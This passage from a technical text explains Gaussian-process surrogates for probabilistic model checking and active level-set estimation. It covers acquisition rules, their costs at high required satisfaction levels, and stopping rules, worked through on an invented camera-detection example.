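Bortolussi and colleagues combined the latent function, the binomial counts and expectation propagation into a method called smoothed model checking. They also proved its basic assumption, that the map is smooth, for one class of systems.

The class consists of continuous-time Markov chains, which jump between states at random moments, at rates that depend only on the present state. In an epidemic model, for example, the state is the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people, and the jumps are infections and recoveries. The parameters x are quantities such as the infection rate. The contract is a formula about what happens within a limited time, such as "the epidemic ends between day 100 and day 120". The theorem is that the satisfaction map has derivatives of every order if the jump rates depend smoothly on x and polynomially on the state.

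The proof starts from a simple observation. A complete record of one run lists how many jumps occurred, of which types and when. Given that record, the formula is either true or false, whatever the infection rate was. So the set S of records that satisfy the formula does not depend on x. The parameters only change how probable each record is:

f(x) = ∫ over S of p(record | x)

The probability density of a record is built from jump rates and exponential waiting times, which all vary smoothly with x. Because a record can contain any number of jumps, the total is a sum of infinitely many smooth terms. This sum is also smooth, because the derivatives grow only polynomially with the number of jumps, while the probability of a very large number of jumps shrinks much faster. The sum of the derivatives therefore stays finite. The same argument works for higher derivatives.

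In the simplest case one can see the result directly. Let events arrive at random at rate r, and let the contract be that fewer than four arrive in one unit of time. As the 2016 journal version of the paper notes, the map is

f(r) = e⁻ʳ (1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6)

which is plainly smooth. Bortolussi and colleagues used this example to test the method at 46 rates between 0.5 and 5, with 20 independent data sets for each number of runs:

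| Runs at each rate | Typical error of the map | True values outside the 95% band | Runs at each rate that plain counting needs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 11% | 11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 6.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 4.8% | 34 |

The typical error is the square root of the average mean squared error. Sharing information between neighbours helps most when data are scarce. With one run per rate, it gives the accuracy of 11 runs per rate without sharing, but with ten runs per rate it is equivalent to having only about 3.4 times as many runs. The band is too narrow when there are few runs, but with more runs its miss rate settles near the nominal 5%.

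A test on an epidemic model with two parameters used 10 runs at each point of a 16 × 16 grid, 2,560 in all, to estimate a smoothed map, and compared it with a reference map based on 5,000 runs at each point. The two maps differed by 3.7% on average. The smoothed map took 1.5 seconds to compute and the reference map about 13 minutes. The smoothed map was too low in one corner, where the true map changes very steeply, because the method uses a single length scale for both the steep and flat parts.

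Such comparisons overstate the method's advantage, because the reference is also far more precise than the smoothed map. The original paper claims a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over naive exploration. The journal version claims one order of magnitude at equal accuracy, which is a better figure for planning.

The same caution applies to Piho and Hillston's comparison of 800,000 runs with 1,440 (10 at each of 144 points), where they judged the "good agreement" from two plots. (The published conference version gives 3,000 runs per point for the reference instead of 2,000, and its text and caption disagree on whether the smaller grid has 144 or 225 points.) They also report numerical errors for a map fitted to data from 400 points, which was off by 0.042 on average and 0.13 at worst where the reference probability was above 0.02. Errors of that size are small enough to show the shape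 of an epidemic but too large for checking a required level of 0.95.

### Why the theorem stops short of a camera in a simulator

The proof requires that x change only the probabilities of the records, not which records pass. *Probabilistic Reachability for Uncertain Stochastic Hybrid Systems via Gaussian Processes* (Vasileva, Shmarov and Zuliani, 2020) proves a similar theorem for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. There too, the parameters affect only the distributions of the random inputs, which must have smooth densities. Under these conditions, the map is smooth even though the system switches abruptly, so abrupt changes in a neural network's output do not by themselves prevent the map from being smooth.

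The proof does not apply to a camera simulation in which the light level varies, because the set of random inputs that lead to a pass is different at every light level. The random inputs are things like the obstacle's shape and colour and the background. The light level changes the image that a dark obstacle produces, and hence whether the network detects it, but not how often a dark obstacle occurs.

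In an extreme version of the invented camera example, 56% of obstacles are pale, the rest are dark, and nothing else is random. The camera detects every pale obstacle above 50 lux and every dark one above 200 lux. The map is then 0 up to 50 lux, where it jumps to 0.56, and it jumps again to 1 at 200 lux.

Random pixel noise can make the map smooth again. If the simulator adds Gaussian noise to every pixel after drawing the scene, and the drawn scene changes smoothly with the light, then changing the light only shifts the distribution of noisy images. For a contract about a single image, the set of images on which the network succeeds stays fixed, as the proof requires. But if the noise is very weak, the map can be mathematically smooth and still rise very steeply. If the simulator switches on headlamps at a certain darkness, the drawn scene changes abruptly at that point, so the assumption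 that it changes smoothly with the light fails.

A second theorem by Bortolussi and colleagues shows that functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel can come arbitrarily close, on average over the domain, to any continuous map. The method therefore does not rule out a map that is continuous but rough, though it may need many more runs to find it. They concede that it is hard to predict how many runs a given accuracy will take, and suggest watching the predicted uncertainty as runs accumulate, which is sensible if the kernel suits the map. For a camera, testers have to check the smoothness assumption against data.

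### Larger numbers of runs

The formulas for μ and Σ require inverting an n × n matrix, and the work grows with n³. This is fast for 144 conditions. But if testers made each of the earlier grid's 55,600 runs at a different condition, the matrix would have about 3 billion entries and take up about 25 gigabytes.

Sparse methods summarise the data from n runs using a smaller number M of inducing points, which are chosen places in the operating domain. The model learns the latent values at those points and predicts the rest of the map from them alone. The computation grows roughly with nM² instead of n³. For 55,600 runs and 100 inducing points, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 300,000. The map loses any detail finer than the spacing of the inducing points.

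Piho and Hillston fit the sparse model by variational inference. Let u be the latent values at the inducing points and q(u) the bell curve that is to approximate their distribution. The method adjusts q to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

ln p(data) ≥ average over q of ln p(data | u) − KL(q(u), p(u))

The first term rewards agreement with the runs. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior p(u), penalises a q that differs more from the starting assumptions than the data justify.

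In their epidemic example, the simulations for the full smoothed model took only 3% of the time needed for the reference map. Fitting the model took 15 times as long as simulating, however, so the total time fell by just over half. With 100 inducing points, the total dropped to about a tenth of the reference. The average error rose from 0.042 to 0.049 and the largest from 0.13 to 0.15. (They add an active version that chooses where to run next.)

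Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how long a run takes. An epidemic simulation takes a fraction of a millisecond. In the gene-expression models that Bortolussi and colleagues studied, simulation took over 85% of the running time, so the time saved depended mostly on the number of runs. Simulation takes an even larger share when each run is a one-minute camera simulation, and a tester with 500 such runs has no reason to accept a sparse model's extra error. Sparse models become useful when runs are fast or come from large logs of recorded driving.

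Stochastic variational versions, which appeared for smoothed model checking in 2022, can handle even more data. The first term of the bound is a sum over observations, so a random batch of a few hundred gives an unbiased estimate of it. The fitting procedure improves q a little with each batch, so it never has to process all the data at once.

### A polynomial instead of a Gaussian process

*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the satisfaction function with a polynomial. The method draws parameter values at random, computes the satisfaction probability at each, and solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently, to find the polynomial's coefficients and an error bound. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with a chosen confidence, the polynomial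 is within the error bound of the true function on all but a chosen small fraction of the domain.

An advantage over the Gaussian process is that the guarantee does not depend on a kernel or a length scale. If the polynomial fits badly, the guarantee still holds, but with a larger error bound. However, if the error may exceed the bound in 5% of conditions, those conditions could lie anywhere, and all of them might fall along the boundary where the camera stops being good enough. Chi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds with respect to the sampling distribution and not at every point.

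The method also needs the satisfaction probability at each sampled condition. Chi and colleagues mainly study models for which a computer can calculate this probability from the equations. For a black box, they estimate it by statistical model checking, which again requires repeated runs at each point. When runs are few and expensive, testers will usually learn more from a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty at each point they can then check with further runs.

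### Why high required levels are expensive

The smoothed maps above mostly describe systems that satisfy their formula some of the time. A safety requirement calls for a probability of 0.95, 0.99 or higher, and in that range a pass/fail run gives much less information.

Suppose the latent value at some condition is either 2.3 or 2.6. The satisfaction probability is then 0.989 or 0.995, so the next run will almost certainly pass in both cases, and a pass barely helps to tell them apart. Fisher information puts a number on this. For one pass/fail run under the Φ model it is

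I(g) = φ(g)² / (Φ(g)(1 − Φ(g)))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. After n runs at the same condition, the standard error of the estimated latent value is about 1/√(nI).

| True satisfaction probability | Latent value g | Information per run | Compared with a run at 0.5 | Runs needed to find g to within ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.637 | 1 | 151 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.342 | 1/1.9 | 281 |
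| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.224 | 1/2.8 | 429 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.072 | 1/8.9 | about 1,340 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.011 | 1/56 | about 8,500 |

The last column uses 95% confidence and a normal approximation, so its values are only approximate in the bottom row, where 8,500 runs would contain only eight or nine failures.

The precision of g determines how precisely testers can place the boundary. In the invented example, g rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in light, so an error of 0.2 in g moves the boundary by 0.25 on the light scale, or a factor of 1.8 in lux. Placing the boundary that precisely takes about three times as many runs at 0.99 as at 0.95, and about 20 times as many at 0.999 as at 0.95.

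A requirement of 0.99 calls for a precise estimate, because a component at 0.985 fails one and a half times as often as one at 0.99. High values do seem easier to estimate on the probability scale. With the 1,340 runs at 0.99, the probability is known to within about 0.005, whereas with the 151 runs at 0.5 it is known only to within 0.08.

Measuring margins requires far fewer runs if the bell curve holds. If the spread is known, a margin carries one unit of information about g at every level, so 96 runs are enough in each row of the table. One margin then gives as much information as about 14 verdicts at 0.99 and 88 at 0.999. If testers must estimate the spread from the same runs, those figures fall to about 4 and 15. This method infers the frequency of rare failures from the scatter of ordinary successes, so its reliability depends on how well the bell curve fits the far tail, which few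 runs reach.

With pass/fail data, the kernel can partly solve this problem by letting runs in other conditions inform the estimate at the 0.95 boundary. A run in dimmer light, where the camera succeeds half the time, carries nearly three times as much information about its own latent value as a run on the boundary. The invented camera at 15 m/s reaches 0.5 at 1 lux and 0.95 at about 110 lux, which are two length scales apart if λ = 1. The correlation between them is only about 0.13, so very little of the extra information applies to the boundary. If the length scale were twice as long, the correlation would be 0.6, and some runs in the dimmer light could be worth making.

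## Choosing the next test

Testers who use a grid decide on every run before they have seen a single result. With a surrogate they can choose each test in the light of the earlier ones. The procedure is a loop:

1. Make a small number of initial runs, spread over the operating domain.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the runs made so far.
3. Score a set of candidate conditions with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a test at each one would be.
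4. Test the candidate with the highest score and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) start with 10 points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random draws. Quindlen and colleagues start one experiment with 50 random settings and another with 100. Letham, Guan and colleagues refit the length scales after every test. Every tenth refit starts from scratch, because an optimiser that always starts from its last answer can get stuck near a poor one.

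Candidates can be drawn at random instead of from a grid. Bryan and colleagues draw new ones in each round, so they can eventually test points that a fixed grid would miss. A short list is enough. When they cut the list from 1,000 candidates to 31, the number of tests they needed in one example rose only from 106 to 123.

### Scoring one condition at a time

Rules are easiest to compare on the latent scale, where the required level of 0.95 becomes h = 1.645. (If the noise in the margins has standard deviation ε, the mean margin must reach 1.645ε. A threshold of zero would correspond to conditions where half the runs pass.) At each condition, the surrogate gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s for the latent value.

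The simplest rule is to test where s is largest. A second rule uses the probability that the surrogate's best guess, above or below the required level, is wrong:

misclassification probability = Φ(−|μ − h| / s)

Bryan and colleagues proposed a third, the straddle rule, which rewards uncertainty and penalises distance from the threshold:

straddle score = 1.96s − |μ − h|

The score is positive when the 95% range for the latent value includes the threshold. Here are three invented candidates for the camera's next test:

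| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mean μ | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.7** |
| Misclassification probability | **0.41** | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Straddle score | 0.35 | **0.43** | 0.02 |
| 95% range of the satisfaction probability | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.98 | 0.948 to almost 1 |
| Margins needed to halve s (noise of 1) | 75 | 9 | 7 |
| Pass/fail runs needed to halve s, roughly | 320 | 18 | 420 |

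Each rule leads to a different test. At A, the surrogate's verdict is almost as likely to be wrong as right, but an error would matter little because the true probability is probably close to 0.95. Halving the uncertainty there would also take 75 margins. At B, the true probability could be anywhere from very low to acceptable, and a few runs would narrow that range considerably.

C almost certainly meets the required level. Its latent value is the most uncertain of the three, but nearly every run there will pass, so testers would learn very little from a pass/fail test. Testers who record only pass or fail should therefore measure uncertainty on the probability scale. The standard deviation on that scale is about 0.16 at B and 0.02 at A and C, so the variance rule also selects B.

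The misclassification rule has a worse problem than slow progress. One more margin at A lowers s there from 0.200 to 0.196, so A still has the highest score and the next test is at A again. Bryan and colleagues saw this happen. They counted how many tests each rule needed to classify 99% of points correctly for two functions of two parameters, and 95% for a function of four:

| Rule | Two parameters, winding boundary | Two parameters, function with jumps | Four parameters |
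|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Misclassification probability | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Largest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Misclassification probability × s | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

They ran the second rule using entropy, another measure of doubt that always leads to the same choice. The functions were formulas without noise, so the counts don't indicate how many tests a camera would need. The ranking of the rules is more useful. Rules that combine closeness to the threshold with uncertainty needed about a sixth to a tenth as many tests as random choice on the two-parameter functions, and about a fifth as many on the four-parameter one.

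The factor 1.96 is a convention. A larger factor spreads the tests farther from the predicted boundary. Letham and colleagues report that *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2018) compared several ways of setting the factor and found none that worked consistently well.

### Sorting conditions into above, below and undecided

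The straddle rule was published without a proof that it eventually separates the points above the threshold from those below it. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) proved this for a similar rule in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*. One of their applications was finding the areas of a lake with too much algae, using chlorophyll measurements taken by a boat.

Their method gives every condition on a grid a confidence interval, μ plus or minus a multiple of s. After each test it intersects the new interval with the earlier ones, so intervals only ever shrink. With a tolerance τ, it then sorts the conditions:

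- above, if the lower end of the interval is higher than h − τ
- below, if the upper end is at or under h + τ
- undecided otherwise

The next test takes place at the undecided condition with the greatest ambiguity, which is the smaller of the distances from the threshold to the two ends of the interval. With a multiple of 1.96, B's interval runs from −0.28 to 2.08. It extends 0.43 above the threshold and 1.92 below it, so B's ambiguity is 0.43, the same as its straddle score. Gotovos and colleagues point out that the two rules are the same if one doesn't intersect each interval with earlier ones. C's interval starts at 1.628, just under the threshold, so C is undecided if τ is zero and classified as above the threshold if τ is 0.05.

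The undecided conditions form the undecided zone of the map. When this zone is empty, the map places every condition on the correct side of some level within τ of the required level, with probability at least 1 − δ. A tolerance of 0.1 on the latent scale corresponds to satisfaction probabilities between 0.939 and 0.960.

For d operating conditions and the squared exponential kernel, the number of tests T that is sure to be enough is the smallest one with

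T / (ln T)^(d+2) ≥ C / τ²

where C depends on the operating domain, the kernel's settings and δ. Halving the tolerance therefore takes somewhat more than four times as many tests.

The proof requires much wider intervals than 1.96 standard deviations. The multiple at test t is the square root of

β = 2 ln(N π² t² / (6δ))

for N grid points. With 400 points and δ = 0.05, it is 4.4 at the first test and 6.1 at the hundredth. At 4.4 standard deviations, C's interval would reach down to a satisfaction probability below 0.5. The proof also assumes normally distributed noise and a kernel that the tester knows in advance, whereas in practice testers estimate the kernel from the same runs.

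A method that sorts conditions during the loop never moves a condition after first placing it. If the early length scale was too long, some conditions may stay in the wrong group. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, sort only at the end, using all the data, and report that this works better in practice.

The grid is another limitation. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, found that the method of Gotovos and colleagues became less accurate on coarse grids and slower on fine ones. Their own rule needs no grid:

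score = s / max(η, |μ − h|)

Without η, this score would rank candidates in the same order as the misclassification probability. The floor η stops a candidate from scoring highly just because its mean is almost on the threshold. With η = 0.5, the scores of A, B and C are 0.40, 0.81 and 0.52, so the next test is at B. With η = 0.1, it would be at A.

One of their six test problems involves a learned component. They trained LeNet-5, a small neural network, to recognise handwritten digits, and then scaled, rotated and sheared the test images. The task was to find which of 23,958 combinations of four distortion settings cause the network to misread fewer than 4% of the digits. Their rule classified the combinations more accurately than the straddle rule and three other methods. The improvement was small here, as it was whenever the good region was in one piece, but it was large when the good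 region consisted of many small, separate areas that made up about 8% of the domain.

Ngo and colleagues selected η from five values but ran the competing methods with recommended settings, which may have favoured their own rule. They also ran each test of the network on the whole set of test digits, so the results contained far less noise than a single pass or fail would.

### Counting what a test reveals elsewhere

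A test also changes the predictions at neighbouring conditions, which the rules above don't account for. For the invented camera at 15 m/s, with the earlier settings (a prior variance of 4, a noise variance of 1 and a length scale of one tenfold change in light) and no runs yet, the variance is 4 at every light level, so the variance rule ranks them all equally. But measuring a first margin at 1 lux, the dark end of the axis, would lower the total variance along the axis from 16 to 13.2, while measuring it at 100 lux, in the middle, would lower the total to 10.4. The test at 1 lux would lower it less because half of what that test could reveal is about darker conditions, outside the operating domain.

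For margins, the effect on every other condition follows from a short formula. If c is the current covariance between the latent values at x and at the tested condition x₊, the variance at x becomes

Σ(x) − c² / (Σ(x₊) + ε²)

Testers can compute this before they make the run, because the variance does not depend on the result.

In *Truncated Variance Reduction*, Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016) add up the variances of only the undecided conditions and choose the test that reduces this sum most. "Truncated" means that variance below a set floor no longer counts, so conditions that the tester knows well enough stop affecting the choice. The method can also account for differences in test cost and in noise between conditions. Both matter for a camera because a night test on a track costs more than a day test and images are noisier in the dark. Zanette and colleagues cite experiments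 in which Truncated Variance Reduction performed about as well as the method of Gotovos and colleagues.

Stepwise uncertainty reduction instead adds up the misclassification probabilities over the whole map:

Q = Σ over x of Φ(−|μ(x) − h| / s(x))

For each candidate, the method averages Q over the possible results of a test there, then selects the candidate with the largest expected drop in Q. At the tested condition, one margin measurement with noise of 1 would lower the misclassification probability from 0.411 to 0.401 at A, and from 0.107 to 0.106 at B. The sum also includes the drops at all other conditions, which can rank B above A, because a test where the surrogate is uncertain usually shifts nearby predictions more.

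Zanette and colleagues aim to enlarge the region that the tester can confidently call good. A condition counts as good when μ − 1.96s > h, and their rule selects the test with the highest expected number of good conditions afterwards. They derive a closed form for margins. The new s at each condition is known in advance, and the new mean rises or falls in proportion to the result, so each condition has a cut-off result above which it counts as good. The expected number is the sum of the chances of passing these cut-offs:

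Σ over x of Φ( (μ(x) − 1.96s₊(x) − h) · √(Σ(x₊) + ε²) / |c(x)| )

where s₊ is the standard deviation after the test. In the example, one margin with noise of 1 at C has a 72% chance of making C count as good. At A and B the chance is practically zero. C is a poor choice for locating the boundary but a good one for a tester who has a few runs left and wants a larger permitted region.

Used alone, the rule can stall if the surrogate starts out predicting that everything is good, because no test can then add anything. To prevent this, Zanette and colleagues keep every candidate's score at or above a small multiple of its s, and they prove that the loop then keeps returning to every grid point. This safeguard considerably improved the results in a trial where the real noise was ten times what the model assumed.

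On two standard test functions, their rule identified the good region more accurately than the straddle rule or the method of Gotovos and colleagues. They also applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find how precise its sensors must be. Each test simulated 500 encounters and returned the share that ended in a near collision. Their threshold corresponds to near collisions in about 27% of encounters, far too many for a real requirement. They show the results as contour plots, without accuracy figures. In this example, their rule expands outwards from a known good point, while the other two rules scatter tests across the domain.

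The same count can cover several required levels at once, which helps if the required level may later rise from 0.95 to 0.99. The tester adds the expected number of good conditions at each level, so a condition that clears all the levels counts once for each.

### An exact look-ahead for pass/fail tests

Looking ahead is harder when tests return pass-or-fail verdicts instead of margins, because the update has no simple formula and choosing one test can require thousands of updates. Lyu and colleagues used approximations. Letham and colleagues, who study human perception, proved that many rules for choosing the next test do not require approximating the update.

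Their theorem concerns a single question: if a test at x\* passes, what is the probability that the latent value at another condition q is below h? In the surrogate, a run at x\* passes when the latent value there plus standard normal noise is above zero. Condition q misses the required level when its latent value is below h. In both cases a normally distributed quantity falls on one side of a fixed number, and the two quantities are jointly normal. The probability that both things happen is therefore a value of the bivariate normal distribution function B, which computers evaluate quickly. Bayes' rule does the rest:

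Pr(pass at x\*) = Φ(a)

Pr(q below h, given a pass) = B(a, b; r) / Φ(a)

Pr(q below h, given a fail) = (Φ(b) − B(a, b; r)) / Φ(−a)

where

a = μ\* / √(1 + s\*²)

b = (h − μ_q) / s_q

r = −c / (s_q √(1 + s\*²))

Here r is the correlation between the two quantities, and c is the covariance between the latent values at q and x\*.

For candidate B, where q and x\* are the same condition, the probability of a pass is 0.78. A pass would raise the probability that B meets the required level from 0.107 to 0.133, and a fail would lower it to 0.014. The result is exact only under the surrogate model, whose current distribution is already a bell-curve approximation when the data are pass/fail verdicts.

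Any rule that depends only on these probabilities can use the theorem, but the choice of rule still makes a large difference. Whether a test at B passes or fails, the best guess is still that B is below the required level. The probabilities after a pass and after a failure average out to the current 0.107, so the expected misclassification probability does not change. The same is true of a single pass/fail test at A or C. If stepwise uncertainty reduction counted only the tested condition, it would score all three candidates zero.

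Entropy avoids this problem because it registers changes in doubt that do not flip a verdict. If p is the probability that a condition is below the threshold, its entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for certainty. One pass/fail test is expected to remove 0.026 bits of doubt at B, 0.006 at C and 0.004 at A. Letham and colleagues add up such reductions over the whole map, a rule they call global mutual information. They also propose a rule based on volume, which favours the test whose result would change the estimated size of the below-threshold region most, in either direction.

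### Why some rules collect tests at the edges

Letham and colleagues compared eight strategies on artificial problems with two, six and eight parameters, repeating each comparison 280 times. One strategy followed a Sobol sequence and ignored the results. With two parameters, every level set rule beat it, and the straddle rule was among the best. With eight parameters, the straddle rule did worse than the Sobol sequence, as did the local rules, which count only a test's effect on the tested condition. The global information and volume rules did well throughout. Stepwise uncertainty reduction was less consistent and seemed to explore too little with eight parameters, possibly because it gives no score to a test that flips no verdicts.

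The straddle and local rules fail because they place too many tests near the edges of the domain. In the six-parameter problem, 99% of the tests chosen by the local information rule had at least one parameter within 5% of either end of its range. The share was 80% for the global information rule, 55% for the volume rule, and 47% for the Sobol sequence. Even coverage would also give about 47%, since 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

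A condition at the edge has neighbours on one side only, so the surrogate is most uncertain there and a test removes a lot of uncertainty about that condition. If measurements were precise, s would soon fall and the next test would go elsewhere. But pass/fail results are noisy. In the eight-parameter problem, the satisfaction probability ranged from 0.5 to 1, and a single verdict at the 0.75 threshold had a standard deviation of 0.43. A test at the edge therefore barely reduces s, and the rule keeps choosing edges, of which there are many in six or eight dimensions.

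This is less of a problem with two parameters. The invented camera's boundary is a straight line from one edge of the operating domain to another, so tests near the line's two ends would help considerably to locate it. The straddle rule is therefore a simple and reasonable choice for a map of speed and light. With more axes, a global rule is safer, and Letham and colleagues needed less than a second to choose a test using such a rule.

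More initial tests also help the local rules. In the six-parameter problem, the local information rule slightly outperformed the Sobol sequence when the first 250 of the 750 tests, rather than the first 10, were spread out evenly. The global rules did best with few initial tests, and their results changed little until the initial tests made up more than a third of the total.

The ranking held in a test based on real data. One of the researchers looked at 1,000 faint striped patterns and reported which side of each contained noise. The team fitted a six-parameter model to the answers and treated the fitted model as the true map. The global rules again came out ahead, and the straddle and local rules failed to beat the Sobol sequence. However, none of the main benchmarks used a threshold as high as 0.95, at which each verdict carries less information.

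Siam, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search*, still give the straddle score with a factor of about 1.96 as the classic rule. They observe that level set methods concentrate tests near the boundary and sample the interior of the good region thinly. This doesn't suit their problem, which is to find a small, varied set of drug candidates that pass several thresholds. Thin sampling could also cause a safety map to miss an unsuspected pocket of failures deep inside the good region.

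### Mapping without a required level

Sometimes nobody has fixed a required level, or the tester needs the whole map to forecast failures. Zanette and colleagues show that if their rule counts good conditions at every possible level at once, and its safeguard is removed, it minimises the sum of the standard deviations over the map, which is a form of general variance reduction.

Methods that reduce uncertainty everywhere are less accurate at any particular level. Letham and colleagues tried two such methods, and in the problems with many parameters both located the threshold less accurately than the Sobol sequence did.

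Quindlen and colleagues also map without a level, but they measure uncertainty on the probability scale. They work with margins and score each candidate by how much a test there would reduce the approximate variance of the satisfaction probability at that same condition:

score = exp(−μ² / ε²) / (2πε²) · Σ² / (Σ + ε²)

The exponential factor is largest where the mean margin μ is zero. Half the runs pass there, and the map is steepest. The other factor grows with the uncertainty Σ. Quindlen and colleagues would ideally minimise the largest variance anywhere on the map, but refitting the surrogate for every candidate would take too long.

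They compared this rule with three others by average error over the whole map. The mean-focused rule tests where the predicted margin is closest to zero, the variance-focused rule tests where Σ is largest, and the third rule tests at random.

- For the adaptive controller, they grew the data from 50 to 450 runs and repeated the comparison from 100 different starting sets. The average error was 29% lower than with the mean-focused rule, 31% lower than with the variance-focused rule and 35% lower than with random choice.
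- For the team of drones in different winds, it was 10–20% lower than with the other rules, over 250 starting sets.
- For the autopilot with four parameters, it was 27% lower than with the variance-focused rule and random choice, but only slightly lower than with the mean-focused rule.

The mean-focused rule did well on the autopilot because the simulated turbulence was weak, so margins varied little between runs at the same setting. The satisfaction probability therefore rose from near 0 to near 1 in a narrow strip around a mean margin of zero, and a rule that always tests in this strip does almost as well as possible. With stronger turbulence, the mean-focused rule fell behind again.

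The exponential factor makes this rule a poor fit for a safety requirement because it lowers the score of conditions with a high pass probability. Where the predicted margin corresponds to a pass probability of 0.95, the factor is 0.067, so the score is 15 times lower than at an equally uncertain condition where half the runs pass. The rule produces a map with a low average error, but it places few runs at the conditions that determine where a required level of 0.95 is met. A tester with such a requirement should use a rule that includes the threshold.

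Piho and Hillston apply active testing to smoothed model checking, also without a threshold. Much of the map for their epidemic model is flat, so a regular grid wastes runs there. They tried two rules, one that tests where the variance of the satisfaction probability is largest and one that tests where the predicted latent mean changes fastest.

They started with a 10 × 10 grid and added 300 points by each rule:

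| Method, 400 points in total | Average error | Largest error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, regular grid | 0.042 | 0.13 | 26.2 s |
| Sparse model, regular grid | 0.049 | 0.151 | 6.2 s |
| Sparse model, variance rule | 0.044 | 0.16 | 8.6 s |
| Sparse model, steepest change | 0.044 | 0.136 | 8.5 s |
| Sparse model, random points | 0.049 | 0.21 | 7.3 s |

Active testing recovered most of the average accuracy that the sparse approximation had lost, and added about two seconds. The gain is modest and comes from one model with fixed kernel settings. With simulations this fast, a tester could also make more runs instead. Active testing is more useful when a run takes much longer than choosing it, for example a minute compared with a second.

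### Running several tests at once

Simulators can often run many tests in parallel, and a crew that has set up a dark test track will want to do more than one run before morning. The ten candidates with the highest scores usually make a poor batch, because they lie close together and the tenth run adds little to the first nine.

With margins, testers can select the first test, update the variances as if it had been run, and use them to select the second. Because the updated variance is lower around the first test, the second is placed farther away. Gotovos and colleagues extend their method to batches in this way and prove a similar bound on the number of tests. For their boat, planning several stops ahead also shortens the route.

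Piho and Hillston draw a large random set of points, group them into clusters, and score only the cluster centres, which are already some distance apart.

Quindlen and colleagues use a random method in the controller and autopilot experiments. They turn the scores into probabilities, draw 1,000 candidates accordingly, and choose 10 of these with a determinantal point process. This is a random selection in which the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities. For two equally good candidates with similarity k, the determinant is

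1 − k²

so a pair with similarity 0.99 has a weight of 0.02 and a pair with similarity 0.1 has a weight of 0.99. The dissimilar pair is about 50 times as likely to be chosen. The batch still favours high-scoring conditions but spreads out among them, and the tester refits the surrogate once for every ten runs instead of after each one.

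## Deciding when to stop and checking the result

Another run always adds a little information, so testers need a rule for when to stop. They can stop when the budget runs out, when the undecided zone is small, or when the surrogate gives a high probability that the whole map is right. Whichever rule they use, they should then check the map with new runs that were not used to fit it.

### Budgets and undecided zones

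A fixed budget is the easiest stopping rule to plan for, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the map. Testing may end while half the operating domain is still undecided, or continue long after the boundary has stopped moving.

One rule is to stop when the undecided zone is empty, but with noisy results that may never happen, because some conditions lie almost exactly at the required level. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, tried this rule on standard test functions and on measurements from two silicon ingots, where the task was to find areas too contaminated for solar cells. The rule worked on the test functions without noise, but with noise the budget usually ran out before the rule was met.

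A more practical rule is to stop when the undecided zone covers less than a chosen share of the operating domain. Suppose the surrogate for the invented camera has the right mean everywhere and a standard deviation of 0.2 near the boundary, on the latent scale where the required level is 1.645. With 95% ranges, the undecided zone extends 0.39 to each side of that level. That is a factor of about 3 in lux, and the zone covers 24% of the operating domain. To shrink it to 5%, the standard deviation must fall to 0.04, which takes about 24 times as many runs near the boundary. At some point, shrinking the zone further isn't worth the extra runs.

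Another approach is to estimate how accurate the sorting already is. The F-score is a common measure of this:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F-score is calculated from the number of conditions correctly sorted as above the required level (TP), the number wrongly sorted as above it (FP), and the number wrongly left out (FN). An existing stopping rule draws many possible maps from the surrogate, computes the F-score of the current sorting against each, and stops when 95% of the scores exceed a target. Ishibashi and colleagues found that, with a target of 0.95, the rule sometimes stopped while the true F-score was still rising, and that the true F-score was often below 0.95 when it stopped. If noise keeps the F-score from reaching the target, the rule may never stop.

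### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The rule that Ishibashi and colleagues propose uses a tolerance band around the threshold, from h − τ to h + τ. At each condition on a grid, the surrogate's mean μ and standard deviation s give three probabilities:

Pr(below h) = Φ((h − μ) / s)

Pr(above h) = 1 − Pr(below h)

Pr(in band) = Φ((h + τ − μ) / s) − Φ((h − τ − μ) / s)

The condition gets whichever label is most probable: above, below or in the band. Its score r is the probability that this label is wrong:

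r = min{ Pr(above h), Pr(below h), 1 − Pr(in band) }

The next test takes place where r is largest, and testing stops when the scores of all conditions add up to 0.01 or less.

The band keeps the rule from repeatedly choosing candidate A, which the misclassification rule did in the earlier example. With τ = 0.5, the band covers satisfaction probabilities from 0.87 to 0.98. A's satisfaction probability very likely lies in this range, so A's score drops from 0.41 to 0.015. B scores 0.107 and C scores 0.026, so the next test goes to B.

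The theorem behind the stopping rule is

Pr(all labels are right) ≥ 1 − Σ r(x)

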